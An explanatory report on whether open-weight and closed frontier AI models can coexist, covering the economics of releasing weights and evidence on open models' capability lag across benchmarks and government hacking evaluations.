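# Can open and closed frontier AI models coexist? Competition, the capability lag and the decision to release weights

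## What are open and closed AI models, and what would a stable mix of them be?

Large AI models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model is usually called closed if its developer keeps it on computers the developer controls and sells access to it, and open if the developer publishes it as a file that anyone can download. The strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, while most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

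Open models came before closed ones. *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), an overview by the software analyst firm RedMonk, starts its history with AlexNet, an image-recognition model that researchers could download in 2012. OpenAI published its first GPT model in 2018, held back the second for nine months in 2019, and kept the third closed in 2020. Open and closed models have existed side by side since then, which is surprising because closed developers sell models that face free and nearly as good substitutes within months, while open developers spend a great deal of money on models and then give them away. Whether this can last depends mostly on costs and incentives.

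### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight (many engineers say "parameter"). The weights hold everything the model has learned. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and IBM's Granite models have 30 billion or fewer.

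Training sets the weights. The developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the network makes a mistake. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the first and most intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, the developer refines the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers. After that, the weights stay fixed and are stored as a file.

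Inference means running the finished model to answer a request. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token of an answer takes another round of calculation with the weights. Many recent models write long intermediate reasoning before they answer, so a hard question can use many times the computing power of an easy one.

Anyone with the weights file can run the model on a big enough machine, inspect it, and train it further on their own data. A closed developer keeps the file and lets customers use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), a paid connection through which a customer's software sends requests and gets answers. The developer can therefore change the price, fix a fault for everyone at once, cut off a customer or retire the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control. Download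 sites can delete their copies, but Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall the copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can still keep its next model closed.

Open models may be free to download, but running them costs money. Some, such as Kimi K3, are far too large for an ordinary computer, so many people use open models through a host, a company that runs them for paying customers, often without having trained them. One host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Some developers also host their own open models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alibaba, which publishes the weights of its Qwen models and also charges for running them on its cloud. To a customer, an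 open model behind a host's API may look just like a closed one, except that another host can offer the same model for less.

Openness also comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access. The first level is models that no outsider can use, such as Google's Flamingo. The next three are models that people can reach only through one application, models with an API, and models whose API also lets customers do some further training. These four levels are "closed". The fifth level is downloadable weights, and the top two add the training data and code, first with restrictions on use and then without. An open model, or open-weight model, is any model at the fifth level or above, which means the public can download its weights, whatever the licence allows and whatever else the developer keeps back.

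### Open weights and open source

Almost no prominent models of this kind are open source, though journalists and companies often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, adopted a separate definition for AI in 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. So that people can exercise these freedoms, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and what the definition calls "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may keep some data private, such as medical records, but must still describe the data and how it obtained and processed them.

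Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe. The data requirement comes from the open source AI definition, not the older software definition that Mozilla prints next to this finding. The standard still appears possible to meet, since five models passed when volunteers tried the AI definition out on existing models: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5. Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists these five and some that failed, including Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral, but cautions that the list is not a certification. The five that passed are research models, well short of the commercial frontier.

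According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a licence that the Initiative has approved for software, but a permissive licence on the weights does not supply the missing data and code. Other open models have tighter terms, and RedMonk notes that Moonshot made its licence more restrictive between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Whether copyright covers weights is unsettled, and if it does not, licences that rest on copyright may have little force.

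Whether a company discloses how it trained a model matters more economically than whether the model is called open. A company that publishes only the weights lets its rivals use the model but does not show them how to make the next one.

### What a model costs, and what an answer costs

Training is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once however many people use the model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A whole research programme costs more, because developers run a long series of experiments before the training run that produces a released model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final training runs for released models.

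The marginal cost of inference, meaning the cost of one more answer, is small. The average cost per user therefore falls as the number of users grows, as the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observed. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 to run for every million tokens. If the developer sells a billion batches of a million tokens, the average cost is $2 per batch. If it sells ten billion, the average cost is $1.10.

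*The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a paper on the economics of automation, states the condition under which a supplier trains a model at all. Write $p$ for the price of a unit of usage, $c$ for its marginal cost, $U$ for the usage expected over the model's life (with later usage discounted) and $F$ for the cost of training. The supplier goes ahead if

$$(p - c)\,U \ge F.$$

With the invented figures above and a price of $1.50, the developer needs two billion sales to recover $F$, about fifty days of the volume that Fireworks was handling in August. If competition pushes the price down to $1.10, it needs ten billion. At a price of $1, no volume is enough. Free weights are therefore awkward for everyone who trains models, because a host that downloads an open model has paid none of $F$ and can stay in business at a price only slightly above $c$.

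How awkward this is depends on the balance between the two costs, which can shift. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) compares the traditional business of selling language models to selling software, which has large upfront costs and low costs per customer. It argues that the comparison would weaken if developers put most of their additional computing power into answering requests instead of training. In the formula, $c$ would grow relative to $F$, so free weights would save a customer a smaller part of the total bill.

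An open developer can also recover $F$ by selling a complement. Two products are complements if one sells better when the other is cheap or good, as ink does when printers are cheap. Cloud computing, chips and consulting are complements of AI models, and RedMonk gives Alibaba, Nvidia and IBM as examples of companies that sell them. If releasing a model brings in extra profit $S$ on such a product, the condition becomes $(p - c)\,U + S \ge F$, and a large enough $S$ can justify training a model that earns nothing by itself. Open and closed models, by contrast, are mostly substitutes, so a cheaper one takes customers from the other.

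### Equilibrium and stability

An arrangement is in equilibrium when no developer gains by changing its own policy, given what the others do. A policy can cover more than whether to release weights. Xu and colleagues, for instance, model a developer that sets its fee and its degree of openness together, anticipating how a customer and a later rival will respond. To be stable, the arrangement must also return after a shock, such as a bankruptcy, a new law or a jump in the price of chips.

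A market can have the first property without the second. In an invented example with four developers, A earns most by staying closed, whatever the others do. B, C and D release their weights and depend on outside programmers to write the software for running open models. The programmers do this only if at least three companies release. While B, C and D all release, each earns $6 million a year. If fewer than three release, those that still do earn $2 million each. Any of the three can earn $4 million by going closed.

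With A closed and the other three open, none of the four would gain by switching. If B alone went closed, its income would drop from $6 million to $4 million, and the same is true of C and D. Now suppose a court forbids D to publish weights for a year. B and C fall to $2 million each, and both go closed because that would earn them $4 million. When the ban ends, D stays closed too, because it would earn only $2 million as the sole open developer, instead of $4 million. The market is now in a different equilibrium, with every model closed, and does not return to the old mix even though the ban is over.

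With a fifth developer, E, in the same position as B, C and D, the outcome changes. When the court stops D, three companies are still releasing weights, the software still gets written, and D rejoins them once the ban ends. This mix can survive the loss of one open developer, but not two at once. Stability is therefore always relative to a particular shock, and several years of coexistence without a shock are weak evidence of it.

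### Coexistence, constant lag and parity

People who say that open models are "here to stay" or "keeping up" may be referring to the frontier, the lag or the gap. The frontier is the highest capability of any publicly available model on a given date. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open model reaching it. The gap is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open model on a given date.

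The weakest claim, coexistence, is that open and closed developers both stay in the market. It would hold even if open models fell two years behind and served only cheap, routine work. Constant lag means that open models stay behind closed ones by a roughly fixed amount of time. The capability gap can still widen. If the frontier rises by two points a month, a three-month lag is a gap of six points, and if progress doubles in speed, the same lag is a gap of twelve. The strongest claim, parity, is that an open model matches or leads the best closed one overall. Leading on one kind of task is not enough. For example, Kimi K3 led a test of front-end web coding in Mozilla's comparison while closed models held the top four places on a general index.

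The claims can also conflict. Lasting parity might end coexistence, because a closed developer has little to charge for if its best model is no better than a free one.

Open and closed models plainly coexist in December 2026. RedMonk counted 51% of the 96 models it was tracking in September as open in some form, and half of the programmers in Mozilla's 2026 survey used both kinds. The lag of open models behind closed ones has been roughly constant in the recent past. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published in June, put the average since January at about four months, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag at 93 days on December 3. The two kinds are not at parity, since Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of every open model on the general index that Raschka uses.

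### Who is in the market

The main closed developers are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta's Llama models were for years the best-known open family in the United States, but Meta joined the closed developers in April 2026 with Muse Spark, which it offered only through its own apps and an API.

Four Chinese companies lead in open models: Moonshot (Kimi), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM). The strongest open model on Raschka's measure is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on November 4. The strongest American open model is Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1. Nvidia (Nemotron), IBM (Granite) and the start-up Thinking Machines (Inkling) also publish weights.

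Several companies release both open and closed models. OpenAI sells access to GPT and gives away gpt-oss, and Google does the same with Gemini and the smaller Gemma. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence and the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under one that restricts commercial use. A closed model can also become open within weeks of its launch, because many developers sell access first and publish the weights later. According to RedMonk, the wait is usually 10 to 14 days for Chinese models and often a hundred days or more for American ones, if the weights appear at all.

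## How far behind closed models are open ones, and is the gap closing?

In 2026, the best open model has mostly been two to six months behind the best closed one on broad indices of capability. The lag tends to be longer, six to ten months, on tests that developers cannot see in advance. The gap narrowed a lot between 2023 and early 2025, but it has probably not narrowed much since, except in coding and perhaps hacking.

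### Measuring in points and in months

The gap in scores is easier to calculate than the lag in time, but points on one index can't be compared with points on another, and few people know what an eight-point gap means in practice. The lag is easier to understand, but a tiny difference in score can change it a lot, because the top score among closed models rises in jumps and then stays flat for months.

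The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one number. In the scores that Epoch AI (2026) published in May, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 150.00. The closed frontier then hardly moved until 18 November, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.45. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94. Because that is just below GPT-5's score, a strict count measures the lag from the day before GPT-5 came out, which puts GLM-5.1 eight months behind.

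If GLM-5.1 had scored 0.3 points higher, it would have beaten both GPT-5 and the slightly stronger GPT-5 Pro. Its lag would then have been measured from the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out, which would have made it less than five months. The index isn't precise enough to resolve a 0.3-point difference, since the uncertainty interval for GLM-5.1 in the same table runs from 147.6 to 157.1.

### A four-month average, step by step

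Epoch AI deals with this problem by treating close results as ties. The method has five steps:

1. For each of the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May 2026, find the open model with the highest ECI score among those already out.
2. List which model held the top score on every earlier date.
3. Draw benchmark results at random from the full collection, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some results turn up twice and others not at all. Recalculate every model's score from this draw, which statisticians call a bootstrap sample, and repeat the exercise many times.
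4. Compare the open model with each past leader within each sample. If the open model wins in at least 5% of the samples, count it as having plausibly caught up with that leader.
5. Find the most recent date on which the leader was a model that the open one had caught up with, and count the days since then.

The lag averages four months over the 148 days. Comparing the two models on the same sample matters because an unusual sample, such as one with many hard mathematics problems, shifts both scores.

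Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.60. The first closed model in the table to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. The best earlier closed model, GPT-5 Pro, scored 150.21. On the scores alone, K2.6 was five months behind the closed frontier.

The 5% rule can shorten that lag. The intervals for K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) and Gemini 3 Pro (150.8 to 161.4) overlap widely. If K2.6 won at least one sample in twenty against Gemini 3 Pro, the lag is counted from 10 December, Gemini 3 Pro's last day in the lead, and is a little over four months. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro took the lead the next day, scoring 153.7 and 154.2. If K2.6 also won often enough against those two, the lag is counted from early February, when the next leaders arrived, and is two and a half months. The same model on the same day can therefore be anywhere from two and a half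 to five months behind, depending on how large a difference counts as real.

The rule also favours open models. An open model that loses to a closed one in 90% of the samples still counts as level with it. Noisier scores also shorten the measured lag, because open models then tie with more of the past leaders. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to exceed the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

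Measuring the gap in points requires no such rule. The gap averaged 8 points over the same period, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. In that time, the closed frontier as a whole rose from 150.0 to 159.4, or about 1.1 points a month. At that pace, 8 points takes roughly seven months, so the strict lag of six months fits the measured gap better than the headline figure of four.

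### The newest open models

Raschka uses a simpler count, with no allowance for error. For each open model, he measures the time between the first day a public closed model had an equal or higher score and the day the open model's weights were published. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The tests in the company's better-known Intelligence Index change from version to version, which makes old and new scores hard to compare.

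When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind the closed frontier. Its score of 337 matched that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. That put Ergo about six months behind the closed frontier and about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open model.

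The growth from 64 to 93 days is normal, because the lag increases by a day every day until the next leading open model appears, and then it drops. Figures from release days therefore show the lag at its lowest. Epoch AI's daily average also includes the days between releases, which is one reason to expect it to be higher than the lags people quote at launches.

Moonshot had started selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, some weeks before it published the weights, and the model looked even closer to the frontier then. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which had 58. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all had 53. Willison wrote that no model with a planned open-weights release had scored so high against the frontier before.

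The 3-point gap widened within about two months. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the model 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index, though changes to the index may account for some of the difference.

### Tests that developers cannot see

Most of the scores so far come from public benchmarks, which developers can prepare for. They can train a model on similar tasks, or on the test questions themselves if those have leaked onto the internet, and they can choose which results to publish. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because developers of open models work harder on the public ones. If so, the four-month estimate of the lag is too low.

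The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek reported that the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The center chose its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

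To combine the benchmarks, the centre borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}.$$

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields (hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of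 the time.

CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch AI's of four differ partly because they count from different dates. CAISI's eight months run from GPT-5's release. Epoch AI would count from the last day GPT-5's level was still the frontier, which on its index was in November 2025, a little over five months before DeepSeek V4 Pro. But CAISI also drew trend lines through the leading American and Chinese models, and these were about eight months apart too.

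In July the centre repeated the exercise with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. Z.ai described the model's coding ability as somewhere between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put its overall ability level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and called it probably the most capable open model at its release. These are some of the results, as percentages:

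| Benchmark | Access | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | Public | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | Public | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | Private | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

On the science questions, GLM-5.2 is level with Opus 4.8 and 4 points behind GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which the centre built and keeps secret, it is 19 points behind Opus 4.8 and 36 behind GPT-5.5.

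Tuning may not explain all of this, because PortBench also tests different tasks from the other two. A private test can also be unusually hard for open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did poorly on a public set of hacking challenges, solving 32% against 71% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek had not included that benchmark in its own report. A developer can therefore make a model look better by choosing which results to publish, even if nobody has trained the model on the test.

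*How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, 8 of them private, with about 110 results in total. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

Developers' own tables are the least reliable guide to the gap. Raschka found Kimi K3 95 days behind on the Progress Index when its weights came out, but the benchmarks that Moonshot published for it in July make it look close to parity. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) went through all 35 and found that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

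### Old benchmarks and hidden models

Benchmarks also become less useful for comparing good models once they all score nearly 100%. In the July evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on three sets of competition mathematics, and GPT-5.5 between 96% and 100%. Including such tests in an average makes the gap look small, however much the models differ on harder problems.

Cloutier and colleagues get round this by splitting the history of language models into eras, each with its own benchmarks, and setting the best result in each era to 100. In the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's open Llama 2 scored 39.9. By December 2024, the open DeepSeek V3 had nearly caught up with GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to its 95.5. But by then OpenAI had released o1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. On the ECI, o1 scores 142.8 and DeepSeek V3 scores 133.1. An open model can therefore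 catch up on the old benchmarks just as closed models gain abilities that those benchmarks do not measure.

These figures also leave out models that companies keep to themselves, because outsiders cannot score them. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition, and Raschka adds that they may have reached a given score privately before any public model did. The lag between the companies' research could therefore be longer than any of these figures, although the lag between public models, which is what customers face, is unaffected.

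Some testing choices can overstate the lag. CAISI switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, but ordinary customers get versions with safeguards on, which may refuse a hacking task that an open model would attempt. Careless setup can also lower an open model's score. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics until the testers used the instructions that Z.ai recommends. These effects are probably smaller than the difference between public and private tests.

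### Hacking and other skills

An average over many skills can hide large differences between them. The gap between open and closed models is best studied for hacking, because governments want to know how long defenders have before criminals can download capabilities that only closed developers offer today.

Britain's AI Security Institute published its first estimate of the lag in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared models on 70 short tasks, the easiest solvable by a data analyst with little security training and the hardest meant for experts with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

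AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the strongest closed model at hacking even when it was released. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also cannot tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

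Together, the tasks and ranges gave a lag of 4 to 7 months. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models from January to September 2025. This is the best evidence of a shrinking lag in any field except coding, though it rests on a handful of models. The institute warned that the result was not a prediction of whether open models would match later closed models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

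For a while those jumps left open models far behind. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the British and American institutes' joint tests of Kimi K3 in July. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The institutes also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The best closed models gained full control of the program through about 20 of them, and Kimi K3 through none. The assessment gives no estimate of the lag in months.

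In October Epoch AI estimated that the best open model at hacking, then GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier (*Open-weight models*). The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were released after that, in November. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it was about as good as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model released about five months earlier, on three new ranges with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest range. AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held". Open models seem to have made up much of the spring jump in roughly half a year.

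Open models also lag further behind in some skills besides hacking, such as understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. On Epoch AI's test of this skill, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. The lag is longer still for models that people can run on their own computers. As of August 2025, models small enough for a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier.

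### The trend since 2023

The table uses Epoch AI's scores to show how long open models took to surpass each level reached by closed models. It counts from the release of a closed model until an open model first scored higher.

| Closed model (ECI score) | First open model above it | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (126.0) | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (130.0) | Phi-4, December 2024 | 6 months |
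| o1, December 2024 (142.8) | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 7 months |
| o3, April 2025 (147.3) | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8 months |

The wait for an open model to match a closed model's score fell from 16 months to 6 by the end of 2024 and has since been between 7 and 9. Individual rows are unreliable because a small difference in score can change the wait by months. An updated version of DeepSeek's R1 missed o1's score by 0.6 points in May 2025, and a slightly higher score would have cut that wait to five months. But there is no sign here that the gap has been narrowing since 2024.

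These waits are longer than the lags earlier in this section because a wait begins when a closed model is released, while a lag begins only when the closed frontier moves past what the open model can do. When Llama 3.1 405B came out, it ended a 16-month wait for an open model as good as the original GPT-4, but by Raschka's count it was only 71 days behind, because it also matched GPT-4o from May 2024. Open models caught up in that period partly because closed ones improved little, with the best closed score rising by just 3 points in the fourteen months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

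In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by an average of three months and about 7 points. In May 2026, its estimates were four months and 8 points. This is weak evidence that open models are falling behind, because the October figures are averages over nearly three years, from January 2023 to October 2025, while the May figures cover only five months. Scores also change as new benchmark results come in. Moonshot's Kimi K2 from July 2025 scored 134.8 points in the October edition and 140.6 in the May edition, though its weights were the same.

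*How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that the lag was smallest in January 2025, around the time DeepSeek released R1. By Raschka's count, however, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, a longer lag than for Llama 3.1 405B before it (71 days) or Kimi K3 (95) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (64) after it. The two sources disagree about when open models came closest, most likely because they use different benchmarks, but neither shows a steady decline in the lag.

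### The forecast that the lag would vanish

A chart popular on Twitter in June 2026 seemed to show that open models' lag behind closed ones on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking steadily since the summer of 2024. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Jamie Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, drew a straight line through the data and found that the lag would reach zero on about 3 December. Dborin did not take the forecast very seriously.

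Dborin then repeated the analysis for all 18 benchmarks on which Artificial Analysis had results. The average lag across them was just under five months at both the start and the end. The lag on the coding index shrank from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the others grew moderately. The full set of benchmarks gave a different impression from the Intelligence Index, and he concluded that the lag is difficult to measure.

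The forecast date of 3 December has passed, and open models still lag. On 4 December, EconoTimes reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed model on the Intelligence Index, which the forecast used. Raschka's 93-day lag is for 3 December, but it comes from the Progress Index, so it does not directly test the forecast.

The flat average of just under five months was a better forecast than the straight line. The line came close for a few weeks in October, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points from the top of that index, but if it had been right, open models would have taken the lead after 3 December and kept extending it. The flat average is a little longer than the 93 days on the Progress Index and about what the British institute found for hacking.

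## Why do open models keep following a few months behind?

Open models keep following because repeating a result costs less than finding it first. After a closed developer has shown that something works, other companies can read the published research, hire people who know the method, use algorithms that have improved since, or train on the answers of stronger models. Open models stay behind because the leading developers have much more computing power and keep improving their own models. Researchers have rough estimates of the total saving, but nobody has measured how much most of these channels contribute.

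### Near the frontier with a tenth of the compute

Training compute is the number of additions and multiplications used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ of these operations and GPT-5 took $6.6 \times 10^{25}$, about eleven times as many. Kimi K2.5 was released less than six months after GPT-5 and still scored within two points of it on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

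| Model | Release | Access | Compute ($10^{24}$ operations) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 33 | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | Open | 4.0 | 142.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 | 148.2 |

Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative but is more confident in its figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which show the same pattern. DeepSeek matched Claude's score three months later with an eighth of the compute. By December it had gained another four points with 5% more compute, so nearly all of that improvement must have come from better methods or data. The compute gap also depends on which leading model is compared. By another speculative estimate, xAI's Grok 4 took 86 times the compute of Kimi K2.5 and scored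 slightly lower.

Each figure covers a single model's training. It excludes experiments and the compute that other companies used to train any models whose outputs went into the training data. Followers still have to pay for experiments and, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on them than on final training runs. But their total budgets are also small. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two companies combined.

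*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Ten times more compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. At that rate, a model that gets 80% of questions right would get about 63% with one-eleventh of the compute, if nothing else changed. But over the same period, techniques that spread through the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, and some companies were many times more efficient than others.

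Compute mattered most at the frontier. It accounted for 77% of the best model's performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end, after the compute behind the best model had grown nearly 5,000-fold. The compute that major developers needed to reach a low fixed score fell by a factor of 50, so old records took less compute to match even as new ones required more. The study leaves out reasoning models and relies on outside estimates for the largest closed ones, so the exact shares may differ in 2026.

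### Research, staff and proof that something works

Published research helps both leaders and followers, so it narrows the gap only if it helps followers more. Google and OpenAI developed the modern language model and the scaling laws that relate its performance to compute, and followers built on that work. But closed developers can also read DeepSeek's papers, which describe new training methods in detail. The 7.5-fold saving from shared techniques gives some idea of how much common knowledge helps, though leaders benefited from it too.

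Staff who change employers bring unpublished knowledge with them. Some researchers have moved from OpenAI to the French open developer Mistral. Researchers also move from followers to leaders, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for lower prices in China. There is no estimate of how many months followers save by hiring, and the net effect of these moves may favour the leaders.

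Followers benefit from knowing that a result is possible, which the leader had to take a risk to find out. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only the outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team came fairly close, scoring 80% on a standard test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Similarly, OpenAI showed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later, with perhaps a tenth of the compute. Both teams also had other clues and skills, so it is unclear how much of their speed came from knowing that the result was possible.

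Cloutier and colleagues see the history of the gap as a series of episodes in which a closed developer makes a breakthrough, then others work out what it did and catch up. By their count, open models took eight and a half months to match the first reasoning model and under five months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first reliable agent. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. That is a lot to conclude from three eras, especially as the result depends on which model is counted as the start of each one. If the agent era began with GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, the catch-up took six months.

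Copying also takes time. Epoch AI assumes that a training run takes about three months, on top of the time needed to work out the method, and the leaders keep advancing during that time. This alone could explain a lag of a few months. But followers also seem to do more than copy. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after the first closed model with the same score. That is probably too little time to study that model and then train a new one from scratch, so Moonshot must have done much of its work in parallel.

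### Later algorithms, chips and other open models

A company that trains a model later can use later algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and all three imply that the compute needed for a given result falls to between a third and a quarter of its previous level each year. At the slower rate, a model released at the same time as Kimi K2.5 would need 1.7 times less compute than GPT-5 to match it, which is far short of eleven times less.

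*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, estimates a much bigger saving. It tracks the smallest amount of compute that had reached each of various scores on the Intelligence Index. Between 2023 and 2025, that amount fell 16-fold a year by one way of averaging and about 60-fold by another. At these rates, the saving over the time between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 would be 3.7- to 7-fold, enough to cover most of the difference.

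But the higher figures are less certain, and they are partly circular as an explanation of the followers' advantage because they include every way of catching up, including distillation. Commenters on the post objected that later models may be better prepared for the tests, and that reasoning models save on training partly by using more compute on each answer. The post forecast a 20-fold saving for the following year, with a range from 2 to 200.

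Some algorithms help the leaders more than the followers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a theory that most progress came from a few methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. A follower that copies such a method and uses it in a small run gains less than the company that invented it and uses it in a large one.

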